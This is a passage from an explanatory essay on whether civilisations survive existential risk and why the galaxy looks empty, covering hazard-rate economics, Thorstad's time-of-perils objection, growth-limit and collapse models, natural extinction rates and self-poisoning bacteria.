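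The arithmetic alone gives no reason to expect the danger to fall. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who has also worked on the economics of growth, argue that it could, because safety is a luxury that people buy more of as they get richer.

In their model, technology grows at a steady rate, and a planner decides each year how much of society's potential consumption to give up for safety. This could mean banning a profitable but risky process, or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

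hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, α sets how fast technology raises the danger, and β sets how fast sacrifice lowers it. In the main example α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people go on consuming the same share of what they could. If instead they hold consumption where it was and put all the gains into safety, x halves, its effect on the hazard is a quarter, and the hazard ends up at half its old level.

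This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, even spending all the gains from growth on safety would not reduce the danger, and a civilisation could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption dwindle to nothing.

As the society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's wellbeing, and the future becomes more valuable, so there is more to lose. At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard starts to fall. Economists call a rise followed by a fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for income inequality, and some have found one for pollution.

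Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing if γ is 1, and less than the one before if γ is higher.

| Value of γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Zero |
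| Below 1 | Levels off above zero | Zero |

The middle case again follows the path 1/6, 1/12, 1/18. When γ is below 1, the planner still cares about survival but values extra consumption too much to keep cutting the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, in line with common estimates in economics. Those estimates come from choices such as how much people work and save, and nobody knows whether the same number applies to how societies treat the risk of extinction. They start their simulation in 1949, assume that technology grows by 2% a year and set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change. In the simulation, the hazard peaks at roughly 0.16% a year in about 2049 and then declines, and the chance of surviving from the present onwards is about 65%.

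Most of the danger in this example comes after the peak, with more than nine-tenths of the total future hazard falling after 2049. In the long run the hazard declines by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. If it declined half as fast, the chance of survival would drop to a little over 40%. A time of perils can therefore last many centuries and still leave good odds of survival, provided the yearly hazard starts low.

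#### Does the pattern fit the evidence?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) collects signs that rich countries have begun to put more weight on safety. Health takes a growing share of spending and research, the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970, and research on alternative energy has expanded. These trends fit the model, but they mostly concern dangers that harm voters in their own lifetimes. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending on smaller disasters that also helps against large ones.

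The model assumes a single planner who makes the best choice for everybody, which leaves out rivalry between states. One participant in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that a country may build dangerous technology because it fears conquest, however rich it is. Wealth could even intensify an arms race by paying for more weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn some of their results.

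#### Would it be safer to stop?

If the danger comes from having a technology, stopping progress does not remove it. The hazard stays constant, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Faster progress can improve the odds by shortening the dangerous period. In the simulation, jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

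The result changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies, as with Bostrom's urn of inventions. The safest course is then to stop inventing altogether. If each invention carries a fixed risk, the pace of invention doesn't change the total risk, as long as people eventually make the same inventions. The danger from nuclear weapons seems to come mainly from their continued existence, since it has lasted for decades after their invention, while a new form of AI might be most dangerous when people first deploy it.

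In a December 2025 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. However, progress is more helpful in some fields than in others. Speeding up vaccines while holding back the engineering of pathogens would do more for safety than speeding up both.

### Thorstad's objection

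Thorstad argues that people who believe the present danger is very high will find it harder to explain why it should fall. They think the risk is high because new technology has given humanity unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

Thorstad assumes a risk of 20% per century. If that risk never changed, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. A time of perils would help only if it were short and the risk afterwards were very low. In the table, the later risk is 0.1% per century. The last column gives his estimate of the benefit, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

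| Length of the time of perils | Chance of surviving it | Benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 64% | 16 centuries |
| 500 years | 33% | 8.3 centuries |
| 1,000 years | 11% | 2.8 centuries |
| 2,000 years | 1.2% | 0.4 centuries |
| 5,000 years | 1 in 70,000 | 0.1 centuries |

If the danger stays high for thousands of years, surviving this century achieves little, because civilisation will probably end in a later one. Thorstad concludes that the higher the risk, the less it may be worth reducing, unless the danger is about to pass. In his 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he called the idea of a short time of perils "probably false". In the later journal article, he makes the milder claim that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

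To go from 1 in 6 per century to 1 in 10,000, the risk would have to fall by a factor of about 1,700 and stay at that lower level. Writers have proposed several causes for such a fall.

#### Wisdom and institutions

Sagan thought the underlying problem was that human power had grown faster than human wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individuals stay much the same. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much.

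He takes unity as an example. Each country now suffers only part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so each has too little reason to prevent one. But several countries each have at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. Even if the risk also fell by a factor of twenty, from 1 in 6 per century to 1 in 120, the median survival time would be about 8,300 years.

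Institutions could make good intentions last. Ord calls the goal "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and treaties, norms and governments keep it low. Some countries already have commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations. Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

Ord's account of the Covid pandemic somewhat supports that doubt. He had expected a clear common threat to unite people, but after a few months countries and political parties fell out. Health agencies he had admired performed badly, and Britain and the United States spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. It is more encouraging that carbon emissions are on a lower path, though this took decades of warnings about damage that people could already measure.

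#### Space settlement and advanced AI

Space settlement could protect a civilisation from disasters that strike one planet. Thorstad thinks it will come too late to end the perils soon, and will give too little protection against engineered pathogens or hostile AI. Rendall (2024) disputes his reasoning in *Space settlement and the time of perils*.

AI could bring about a faster and larger change than the other proposals. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* describes how advanced AI might forecast disasters far more accurately, so that those in power would make fewer fatal mistakes. If defence also became permanently easier than attack, a civilisation could stay stable for a very long time. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside as too complicated for his paper, so his case against a short time of perils is incomplete. But AI is also the largest danger in Ord's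 table, and a stable tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if nobody died.

### Replies to Thorstad

Part of the dispute concerns an older economic model, from a 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that model, the danger comes from consumption, and society can reduce it by moving workers and researchers into safety. Thorstad objects that engineered pathogens and AI become dangerous because technology advances, not because people consume more. The newer model addresses this objection, since technology itself raises the hazard in it. It does not address his other objection, that real governments neglect safety because each country would rather leave the cost to others and elections reward quick results.

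In an online discussion of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader argued that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable, so a similar fall in existential risk should not seem incredible. Thorstad answered that long survival usually needs the risk to fall both quickly and indefinitely, and that somebody has to show what would cause this. The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because engineers learned from many crashes and a civilisation cannot learn from its own extinction.

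Another participant suggested that the number of dangerous technologies to discover may be limited. If there were ten, and each had a one-off 10% chance of destroying a civilisation, about 35% of civilisations would survive them all and then be safe. This would satisfy the finite-total condition even if civilisations grew no wiser. The argument would fail if some inventions stayed dangerous for as long as people knew how to make them.

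The same participant questioned whether a fall in risk needs special justification. Human history shows that the risk was low for most of the past. If it is now high, it may stay high or fall again, and it isn't obvious that we should assume it will stay high. Others replied that a steady upward trend, or a rare and sudden jump, would suggest that the risk will stay high. The participant conceded part of this. Past patterns can't show whether the risk will fall, because that depends on what future technologies do.

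Even a modest chance of a large fall in risk greatly raises the odds of very long survival. Suppose the risk per century is now 1 in 6, with a 10% chance that it halves every century and a 90% chance that it never changes. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 7%, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that the risk falls.

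## The view that civilisations survive but do not keep growing

A civilisation could survive its most dangerous period and still not settle the galaxy. Some writers think most civilisations either stop growing or collapse and rebuild, remaining on one planet or a few. If so, the galaxy could contain many old civilisations that we would struggle to notice.

### The sustainability solution

In 1975, the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations could travel between the stars, they would have reached Earth by now, so there are probably none in our galaxy. He assumed that they would spread through space as people have spread across the Earth. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain. A civilisation that grows this way would eventually have to slow down or collapse.

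Exponential growth reaches physical limits quickly. Humanity's energy supply was around 10 trillion watts and had doubled in 30 years, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014). The table shows how long the supply would take to reach three much larger amounts if it kept doubling at that rate.

| Energy supply equal to | Time needed |
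|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 400 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,350 years |
| The output of 200 billion stars like the Sun | 2,500 years |

Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no civilisation could keep up this rate for 2,500 years. Suppose a population fills a sphere of space evenly and grows by 1% a year. The sphere's radius must then grow by a third of 1% a year, and once the radius passes 300 light years, the edge would have to move faster than light. McInnes called this the "light cage limit" in 2002.

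Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that an empty-looking sky rules out only civilisations that sustain rapid growth across the galaxy. Others may have grown slowly from the start, slowed down in time to avoid collapse, or collapsed and left a smaller population. Among human societies, the !Kung San of the Kalahari did not expand exponentially, and Easter Island still had inhabitants after its population fell. A slow-growing civilisation could still settle other planets, but it might not have had time to reach us.

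On this view, the silence makes it somewhat more likely that humanity needs to stop growing exponentially to avoid collapse, but it doesn't prove it. The limit on growth might apply only after a civilisation has filled its solar system, or there may be no such limit and other civilisations may have failed for different reasons.

*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) restates the idea in economic terms: lasting civilisations would keep their economies steady or let them shrink. That would protect them from running out of resources, but they could still destroy themselves in other ways, such as nuclear war.

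### Wong and Bartlett's burnout hypothesis

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a reason growth would have to end. They start from Bettencourt and colleagues' finding that wages, patents, crime and other products of social contact in cities grow faster than population. These quantities are roughly proportional to N^β, where N is the population and β is about 1.2. When a city's population doubles, they rise by a factor of about 2.3, which is an increase of about 15% per person.

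Bettencourt and colleagues described a city's growth with the equation

dN/dt = a × N^β − b × N

where dN/dt is the rate of population growth, a × N^β is the growth that the city's output would allow, and b × N is the part that goes on supporting existing residents. If β is 1, growth is exponential at most. If β is above 1 and output exceeds upkeep, growth is faster than exponential and the population would become infinite at a definite date. Real cities cannot do that, so they either collapse or find an innovation that changes the terms of the equation and postpones the crisis.

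Each innovation delays the next crisis for less time than the one before. The interval before the next crisis is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population, so with a β of 1.2, a population 32 times as large has half as long to prepare. If the first interval is 100 years and the population doubles from one crisis to the next, the second interval is about 87 years.

| Interval | Population at the start, relative to the first | Years until the next crisis |
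|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 100 |
| 5th | 16 | 57 |
| 10th | 512 | 29 |
| 20th | 524,288 | 7 |

If a major innovation takes 30 years, this society fails in the tenth interval, nearly 600 years after the start. Even with faster innovation it could last only about 770 years, because the intervals add up to no more than that, however many there are. Wong and Bartlett state that with β between 1 and 2 a civilisation could in theory continue forever by meeting every deadline. That is true if the population rises by the same amount between crises, but not if it doubles each time.

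Wong and Bartlett then extend the argument from cities to planets. The internet lets people interact as if they all lived in one city, so a connected world might grow in the same way. It would eventually miss a deadline and suffer "burnout", a collapse that some of its people would probably survive. The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises the danger and puts stability before growth. It has to make this change before burnout, and it will fail if nobody knows how, even if people recognise the danger.

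"Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening" gives three small examples of people changing course: the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling, and the reduction in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. In each case people limited one harmful activity while the economy kept growing, so the examples show that cooperation is possible but not that a civilisation can give up growth.

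If the hypothesis is right, civilisations either burn out early or choose stability and last much longer. We cannot infer from the silence how many take each path, because neither kind spreads through the galaxy. Wong and Bartlett say there is no evidence yet for the hypothesis beyond its basis in the growth of cities and other living systems.

#### The published objection

In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, a comment in the same journal, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) dispute that collapse and stability are almost the only outcomes. They argue that a pattern in cities need not hold for a whole civilisation. It also does not hold for every city. In Indian cities, for example, crime grows more slowly than population, with an average β of 0.87.

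They also think Wong and Bartlett overlook learning. Societies can study others that reached a crisis earlier, governments can restrain dangerous growth, and people can learn of dangers from research such as Wong and Bartlett's own. This is plausible for problems that strike one country at a time, but if a crisis hit the whole connected world at once, there would be no earlier case to learn from.

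Wong and Bartlett cite the abandonment of Angkor, Babylon and Chichen Itza as evidence that cities can fail. Jackson and Criado-Perez answer that these collapses were local, and that neighbouring or later societies took over much of what remained. Humanity as a whole has never collapsed in this way.

World population also grew faster than exponentially for a long time, but its growth then slowed without a global collapse or a worldwide decision to put stability first. This shows that one kind of runaway growth can end without either, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because energy use and economic output have continued to rise.

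Jackson and Criado-Perez's argument requires only a realistic chance of continued growth, because a few growing civilisations could be enough to make the galaxy look inhabited. They do not claim that such growth is likely. Wong and Bartlett do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper left open the possibility of a galaxy-wide civilisation.

### Repeated collapse and recovery

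In the simulation by Blanco and colleagues, a civilisation can collapse many times in 1,000 years. They ran each of their ten imagined futures 200 times, with slightly different inputs. Each year, technology advances and resources shrink by fixed amounts. The civilisation collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. The yearly chance of a disaster ranges from zero to 0.5% across the ten futures. After a collapse, the civilisation loses some technology, is inactive for up to about a century, and restarts with part of its original resources.

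The table gives results for six of the futures.

| Future | Share of time active | Average number of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age: equal and rich in resources | 100% | 0 |
| Transhumanism: people merged with technology | 99% | None in about two-thirds of runs |
| Deus Ex Machina: aggressive technological expansion | 91% | 1.5 |
| Ouroboros: repeated decline and regrowth | 87% | 2 |
| Restoration: rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 57% | 7.5 |
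| Living with the Land: low-impact but short of resources | 38% | 6.6 |

Across all ten futures, civilisations were active between 38% and 100% of the time. Seven of the ten collapsed in every run. How fast a society used up resources and the fraction it recovered after a collapse usually had the largest effects. The exception was a high-technology future with a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster, where that hazard mattered most.

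The share of time the low-impact society is active depends heavily on how much of its resources it recovers after each collapse. Once its original stock is gone, it alternates between 24 active years and 100 dormant ones, so in the long run it is active 19% of the time. The 38% figure is higher because it includes the first 240 years, before any collapse. If the society recovered 80% of its original resources after each collapse instead of 10%, it would be active for 192 years at a time, or 66% of the time in the long run.

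Blanco and colleagues chose these inputs to match written descriptions of the ten futures, rather than basing them on measurements of real collapses. For example, they assumed that societies ruled by a few people recover slowly. The amount of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect in the model, but only because the model assumes that technology changes neither resource use nor the chance of disaster.

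The model also restarts every society after a collapse, so it cannot estimate the risk of extinction, and it leaves out settlement of other star systems. Blanco and colleagues suggest that intermittent activity could help explain why we have not detected any other civilisations. The effect is small on its own, because if every civilisation were active 38% of the time, the number we could detect would fall by a factor of only 2.6.

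### Corbet's limit on technology

A civilisation might also stop expanding because its technology stops improving. The astrophysicist Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology everywhere levels off somewhat above ours. In this view, no civilisation runs a powerful radio beacon for millions of years, and none builds a Dyson sphere, an array of collectors that captures most of a star's light, because it either can't or has no use for so much energy.

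Corbet suggests that progress may already be slowing. He mentions research that finds scientific papers and patents becoming less disruptive, slower improvement in computer chips, and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979. These trends are weak evidence for a permanent limit. Energy use per person can fall in one rich country while the world's total rises, and AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Corbet accepts that the slowdown may be temporary but thinks progress must reach a limit eventually. That limit could still allow travel between stars, which he considers possible, though very slow, even with technology close to ours.

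He therefore needs another reason why probes have not explored the whole galaxy. He supposes there are about 100,000 civilisations, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between a single civilisation and ten billion. In his account, a civilisation that sends out self-copying probes loses interest after about 100 encounters because the others are much like itself, and it also worries that its probes might become dangerous. At a thousandth of the speed of light, the 100 encounters would take nearly two million years, by which time the probes would have covered about 0.1% of the galaxy.

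However, if all 100,000 civilisations did this, an average place in the galaxy would lie within the explored regions of about 100 of them, so probes should have reached our solar system many times. Corbet responds that civilisations may detect their neighbours' stray radio signals first and never bother to send probes. He acknowledges that the weakest part of his argument may be that it requires every civilisation to stop exploring or never start.

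### Would one exception fill the galaxy?

Any explanation that attributes the silence to restraint has the same problem. Hart pointed out that, to explain the silence, a lack of interest in space travel would have to hold for every civilisation throughout its history. It could explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but they might have changed their minds a thousand years later. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for treating all civilisations as one unchanging culture.

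The arithmetic is the same as for a hazard rate, with the launch of a successful settlement programme in place of a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each last a million years. For at least an even chance that none ever starts to expand, each must have less than about a 1 in 14 million chance of starting in any given century. With Corbet's 100,000 civilisations, the figure is 1 in 1.4 billion. This calculation assumes that civilisations decide independently. A law of physics that made settlement impossible would stop them all, so the objection is much weaker against a physical limit than against a preference for staying at home.

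A single civilisation can also contain people who disagree. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) points out that when imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. Even if most people prefer to stay at home, a few may leave, and their descendants will eventually outnumber everybody else. Sagan and William Newman had argued that any civilisation that survives must lose its territorial and aggressive tendencies, down to the last individual. Hanson replies that they give no reason to expect this to happen so reliably. He thinks that preventing expansion would take a strong world government that controlled childbearing, economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

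Such a government is possible. The surveillance and global governance that Bostrom considers as protection against dangerous inventions could also stop people from launching settlement ships. But the government would have to prevent every successful departure, because signals between stars take years and a distant colony could ignore its orders.

Wright and colleagues also argue that living sustainably doesn't prevent expansion, because each planet's population can stay constant while the number of settled planets grows. In their model, one ship from each colony every 10,000 years is enough to fill the galaxy within a billion years. If every ship founded a colony, the number of colonies would grow by only about 0.007% a year. A ship couldn't carry enough people to relieve crowding at home, so its builders would presumably have other motives. Sustainable living could even help expansion by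 giving each colony more time to send ships.

A civilisation that did expand might be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) agrees that civilisations are unlikely to all refuse to expand, but argues that one could spread while using little energy and avoiding planets with life. This would explain why we see no giant structures around other stars. But the explanation again requires restraint, because every branch of the civilisation would have to leave Earth alone and use little of what it found elsewhere.

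None of this shows that most civilisations expand, since nearly all of them could stay put for millions of years and one exception would still be enough to fill the galaxy. Restraint explains the silence better if there have been very few civilisations. If a single civilisation lasted a million years and had about a 1 in 14,000 chance per century of starting to expand, it would have an even chance of never doing so. But in that case, as Wright and colleagues point out, the main reason for the silence is that civilisations are rare.

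## What the extinction record says about species that change their surroundings

Nobody has seen a technological civilisation end, but biologists have a long record of extinct species. More than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct. Researchers can use this record to estimate how quickly a species like ours would die out if it posed no danger to itself. The record also includes organisms that poisoned their own habitat and animals with unusually large brains, and some writers treat these as small-scale precedents for what technology might do to its inventors.

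### The natural extinction rate

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assessed the natural extinction rate of humans using how long we have already survived. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because we have not died out, and adding up the known natural hazards would leave out any undiscovered ones. Our survival time reflects both kinds, because our ancestors had to live through them all.

These estimates assume that the yearly risk of extinction is constant, which fits the fossil record of many groups reasonably well. Fossils from Ethiopia show that people with modern anatomy were alive about 200,000 years ago. A species facing a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would have about one chance in 500 million of surviving that long. At 1 in 14,000 the chance is roughly one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it is one in ten. The true risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably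 below 1 in 87,000, and a longer record would lower both limits.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly hazard probably below | Yearly hazard almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils with some older features | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
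| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Even at 1 in 87,000 a year, 89% of species like ours would survive the next 10,000 years, and half would survive the next 60,000. If civilisations on planets like Earth usually last only a few centuries, natural hazards are not the reason.

The last row needs more caution than the others because its two million years cover the whole genus *Homo*. Several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived, so a single species could face a higher hazard than the genus.

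All the limits also assume that natural hazards are no worse for us than they were for our ancestors. Our numbers, wide range and varied diet have probably made most of them less dangerous. Disease may be an exception, because travel spreads it faster. But modern conditions would need to have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times, for it to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year.

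### Whether our own survival misleads us

Because only survivors can study the record, people would find a long history of survival even if the risk of extinction had been high and their ancestors had been lucky. This is an observation selection effect, and its size depends on how a species becomes able to study its own past.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried four assumptions about how the ability arises: from a single chance event, from a chance event that grows more likely over time, from several chance events in a row, or always after the same length of time.

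If a single chance event is enough for a species to develop science, the bias is small. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years but need a million years to develop science, so nearly all of them die out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because those that needed longer are already extinct. Their histories would be short, so a history as long as ours is still good evidence of a low hazard. In the worst case, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 50,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises to about 1 in 12,000.

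The bias would be much more serious if every species took the same fixed time to develop science. If that time were 195,000 years, any species able to ask about the hazard would have survived at least that long, so our 200,000 years of survival would be almost no evidence about it. The two middle assumptions can produce nearly as much bias, but only if the chance of developing science within the first 10,000 years is below one in a trillion.

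Snyder-Beattie's team thinks that much certainty is unreasonable. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so development did not follow a fixed timetable. This evidence supports their case only modestly, because people who could make art and blades were still far from being able to date fossils.

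A better check comes from events that had little influence on whether humans would evolve to study them.

| Event | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| Extinction of a given mammal species, high estimate | Once in 560,000 years |
| Extinction of a given mammal species, lower estimate | Once in 2.5 million years |
| Impact of an asteroid at least 5 km across | Once in 6 million years |
| Mass extinction | Once in 30 million years |
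| Outpouring of lava on a continental scale | Once in 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | Once in 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | Once in 170 million years |

All of these happen less often than the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. One other hazard, very large volcanic eruptions, exceeds it. By a recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once in 17,000 years, but they do not usually threaten extinction. The largest of the past two million years took place 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

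### Catastrophes that would sterilise a planet

Catastrophes that destroy all life on a planet, or the planet itself, would leave no fossil record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that nearly four billion years of life on Earth does not show that they are rare. Even if such catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would live in one of the few regions that had escaped.

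They got round this problem by using the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang and later than many habitable planets. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that sterilising events happen less than once every 1.1 billion years on average.

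In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent found an error in Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning. Suppose catastrophes strike each planet once in a billion years on average, and observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve. A planet's chance of surviving that long is exp(−4.6), or about 1%, whether it formed early or late. Frequent catastrophes would reduce the number of observers on early and late planets by the same proportion, so Earth's late formation is no evidence of how frequent they are. Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation would work only for catastrophes that could also strike before the planet existed, which excludes asteroid impacts, for example.

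Vacuum decay, a hypothetical danger, does meet that condition. Empty space would change to a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. No habitable planet could form later in a region where this had happened. A planet that formed four billion years after another would need its region to have escaped for four billion years longer. At an average of one event per billion years, that would make the later planet about 55 times less likely to exist.

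In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date of Earth's formation mainly to argue against frequent vacuum decay. For black holes or exotic matter that might destroy planets, they cite the survival of other planets and very old stars. For impacts and exploding stars, they rely on direct measurements. Kent's objection therefore refutes the general argument but not the case against frequent vacuum decay.

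The same reasoning applies to one danger people might create, the possibility that a particle accelerator could set off vacuum decay or produce matter that consumes the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, by one estimate at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Kent replied that the report behind the 1,000-fold estimate supports only a factor of ten under its most cautious assumptions. He also disputed that one in a trillion is reassuring when the loss would include all future generations. Even so, similar collisions have happened many times in nature, whereas nuclear arsenals have no natural precedent.

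### What Mayr wrote about intelligence

Some writers argue that intelligence is a biological liability, and they usually credit the idea to Ernst Mayr. Chomsky (2010) writes in *Human intelligence and the environment* that Mayr argued against Carl Sagan that intelligence is "a kind of lethal mutation". In this account, bacteria and beetles flourish, more intelligent species are less successful, and humans will probably not last long. Chomsky was summarising Mayr's argument, but others have since repeated the phrase as Mayr's own verdict. Heinberg (2025), for instance, writes in *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?* that Mayr reached this conclusion late in life.

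The phrase does not appear in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), and nor does the argument that intelligence kills the species that have it. Mayr's point was that it hardly ever evolves. He estimated that Earth has had perhaps 50 billion species, of which only one became intelligent enough to found a civilisation. He could think of two explanations: either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Neither implies that it is deadly. Chomsky may also have had in mind an essay that Mayr published in 1994, *Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?*

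Chomsky also reports Mayr as saying that the average species lasts about 100,000 years, roughly as long as modern humans have existed. This does not mean that humans are due for extinction. In the debate, Mayr used the figure only to estimate how many species there have been, and he warned that lifespans vary enormously. The figure is also low for a mammal, since even the high estimate of mammal extinction rates implies an average of about 560,000 years. If extinction risk does not change with a species' age, a species that has reached the average age is no more likely to die out soon than a young one.

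Mayr said civilisations are inevitably short-lived. He imagined aliens who signal to Earth for a billion years and give up in 1900, just too early for an answer. But his evidence came from the twenty or so regional civilisations of the past 10,000 years, such as those of Egypt and the Maya.

Sagan replied that natural hazards favour civilisations with technology. He put the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys civilisation in the next century at about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, half of all undefended civilisations would be destroyed within about 140,000 years, so any that lasted much longer would probably have needed radar and radio to track approaching objects. Mayr called this unrealistic and asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for skill in electronics. Selection of that kind would indeed need many civilisations, some of which survived because they already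 had the technology, whereas people in a single civilisation would have to foresee the danger.

### Bacteria that poison themselves

There is clear evidence, at least from the laboratory, that organisms can kill themselves by altering their habitat, whereas intelligence has no clear record of killing the species that have it. For *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* (2018), Ratzke and Gore grew 119 kinds of soil bacteria on sugar and urea. Nearly all made their surroundings more acidic or more alkaline. Ratzke and Gore then chose four species from a strain library to see how such changes affect the bacteria that cause them.

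| Species | Effect on surroundings | Conditions it prefers or tolerates better | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lactobacillus plantarum* | More acidic | Acidic | Helps itself |
| *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* | More alkaline | Alkaline | Helps itself |
| *Pseudomonas veronii* | More alkaline | Acidic | Can die out |
| *Serratia marcescens* | More acidic | Alkaline | Can die out |

In the experiment, *Pseudomonas* grew, made its medium alkaline and died out. Adding a buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity, prevented this, as did giving the bacteria less food. They grew well at first, so they died because they changed the medium too much, not because the starting conditions were lethal.

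Ratzke and Gore reproduced this result with a simple model. In the model, bacteria grow fastest at their preferred acidity, grow more slowly as the acidity moves away from it, and eventually die. Larger populations change the acidity faster. If the bacteria shift it away from their optimum, the population dies out whatever the starting conditions.

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, found such self-extinction in a wide variety of microbes. In these real cultures too, it was more likely in dense populations, so helping the bacteria grow could kill them, while slowing their growth with an antibiotic could save them. The same study also reports that some populations crashed and recovered repeatedly instead of dying out. Cornejo, Rozen and colleagues (2008), in *Oscillations in continuous culture populations of Streptococcus pneumoniae*, found that the population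 of a single strain rose and fell by a factor of up to 100,000.

A second species can stop a population from poisoning itself. *Serratia* acidifies the medium and *Pseudomonas* makes it alkaline, so the two can keep each other alive if the medium is sufficiently buffered. But when *Pseudomonas* poisons itself, it can also kill *Lactobacillus*, which cannot tolerate alkaline conditions.

*Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms* (Ronin, Hansen and Burmølle, 2025) describes a bacterium that travels in swarms. A swarm spread across an entire plate in about 11 hours and strongly acidified it within a day. After three days, many of the cells were still active but could no longer multiply, even when the researchers moved them to a less acidic medium. Adding either a buffer or a second species that made the plate less acidic prevented this. Spreading out did not protect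 the swarm, because the bacteria acidified each new area too.

These experiments show that a population can grow quickly and then die from the effects of its own growth. But a flask or a plate is small and closed, with nowhere to escape to and few other organisms to undo the damage. Unlike bacteria, a technological species can also foresee a danger and agree to consume less, although the previous sections left open whether it would do so in time.

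### When natural selection leads to extinction

Biologists call it "evolutionary suicide" when a population adapts in ways that drive it extinct. This can happen because natural selection favours individuals that leave more offspring than their neighbours, even if their success harms the population.

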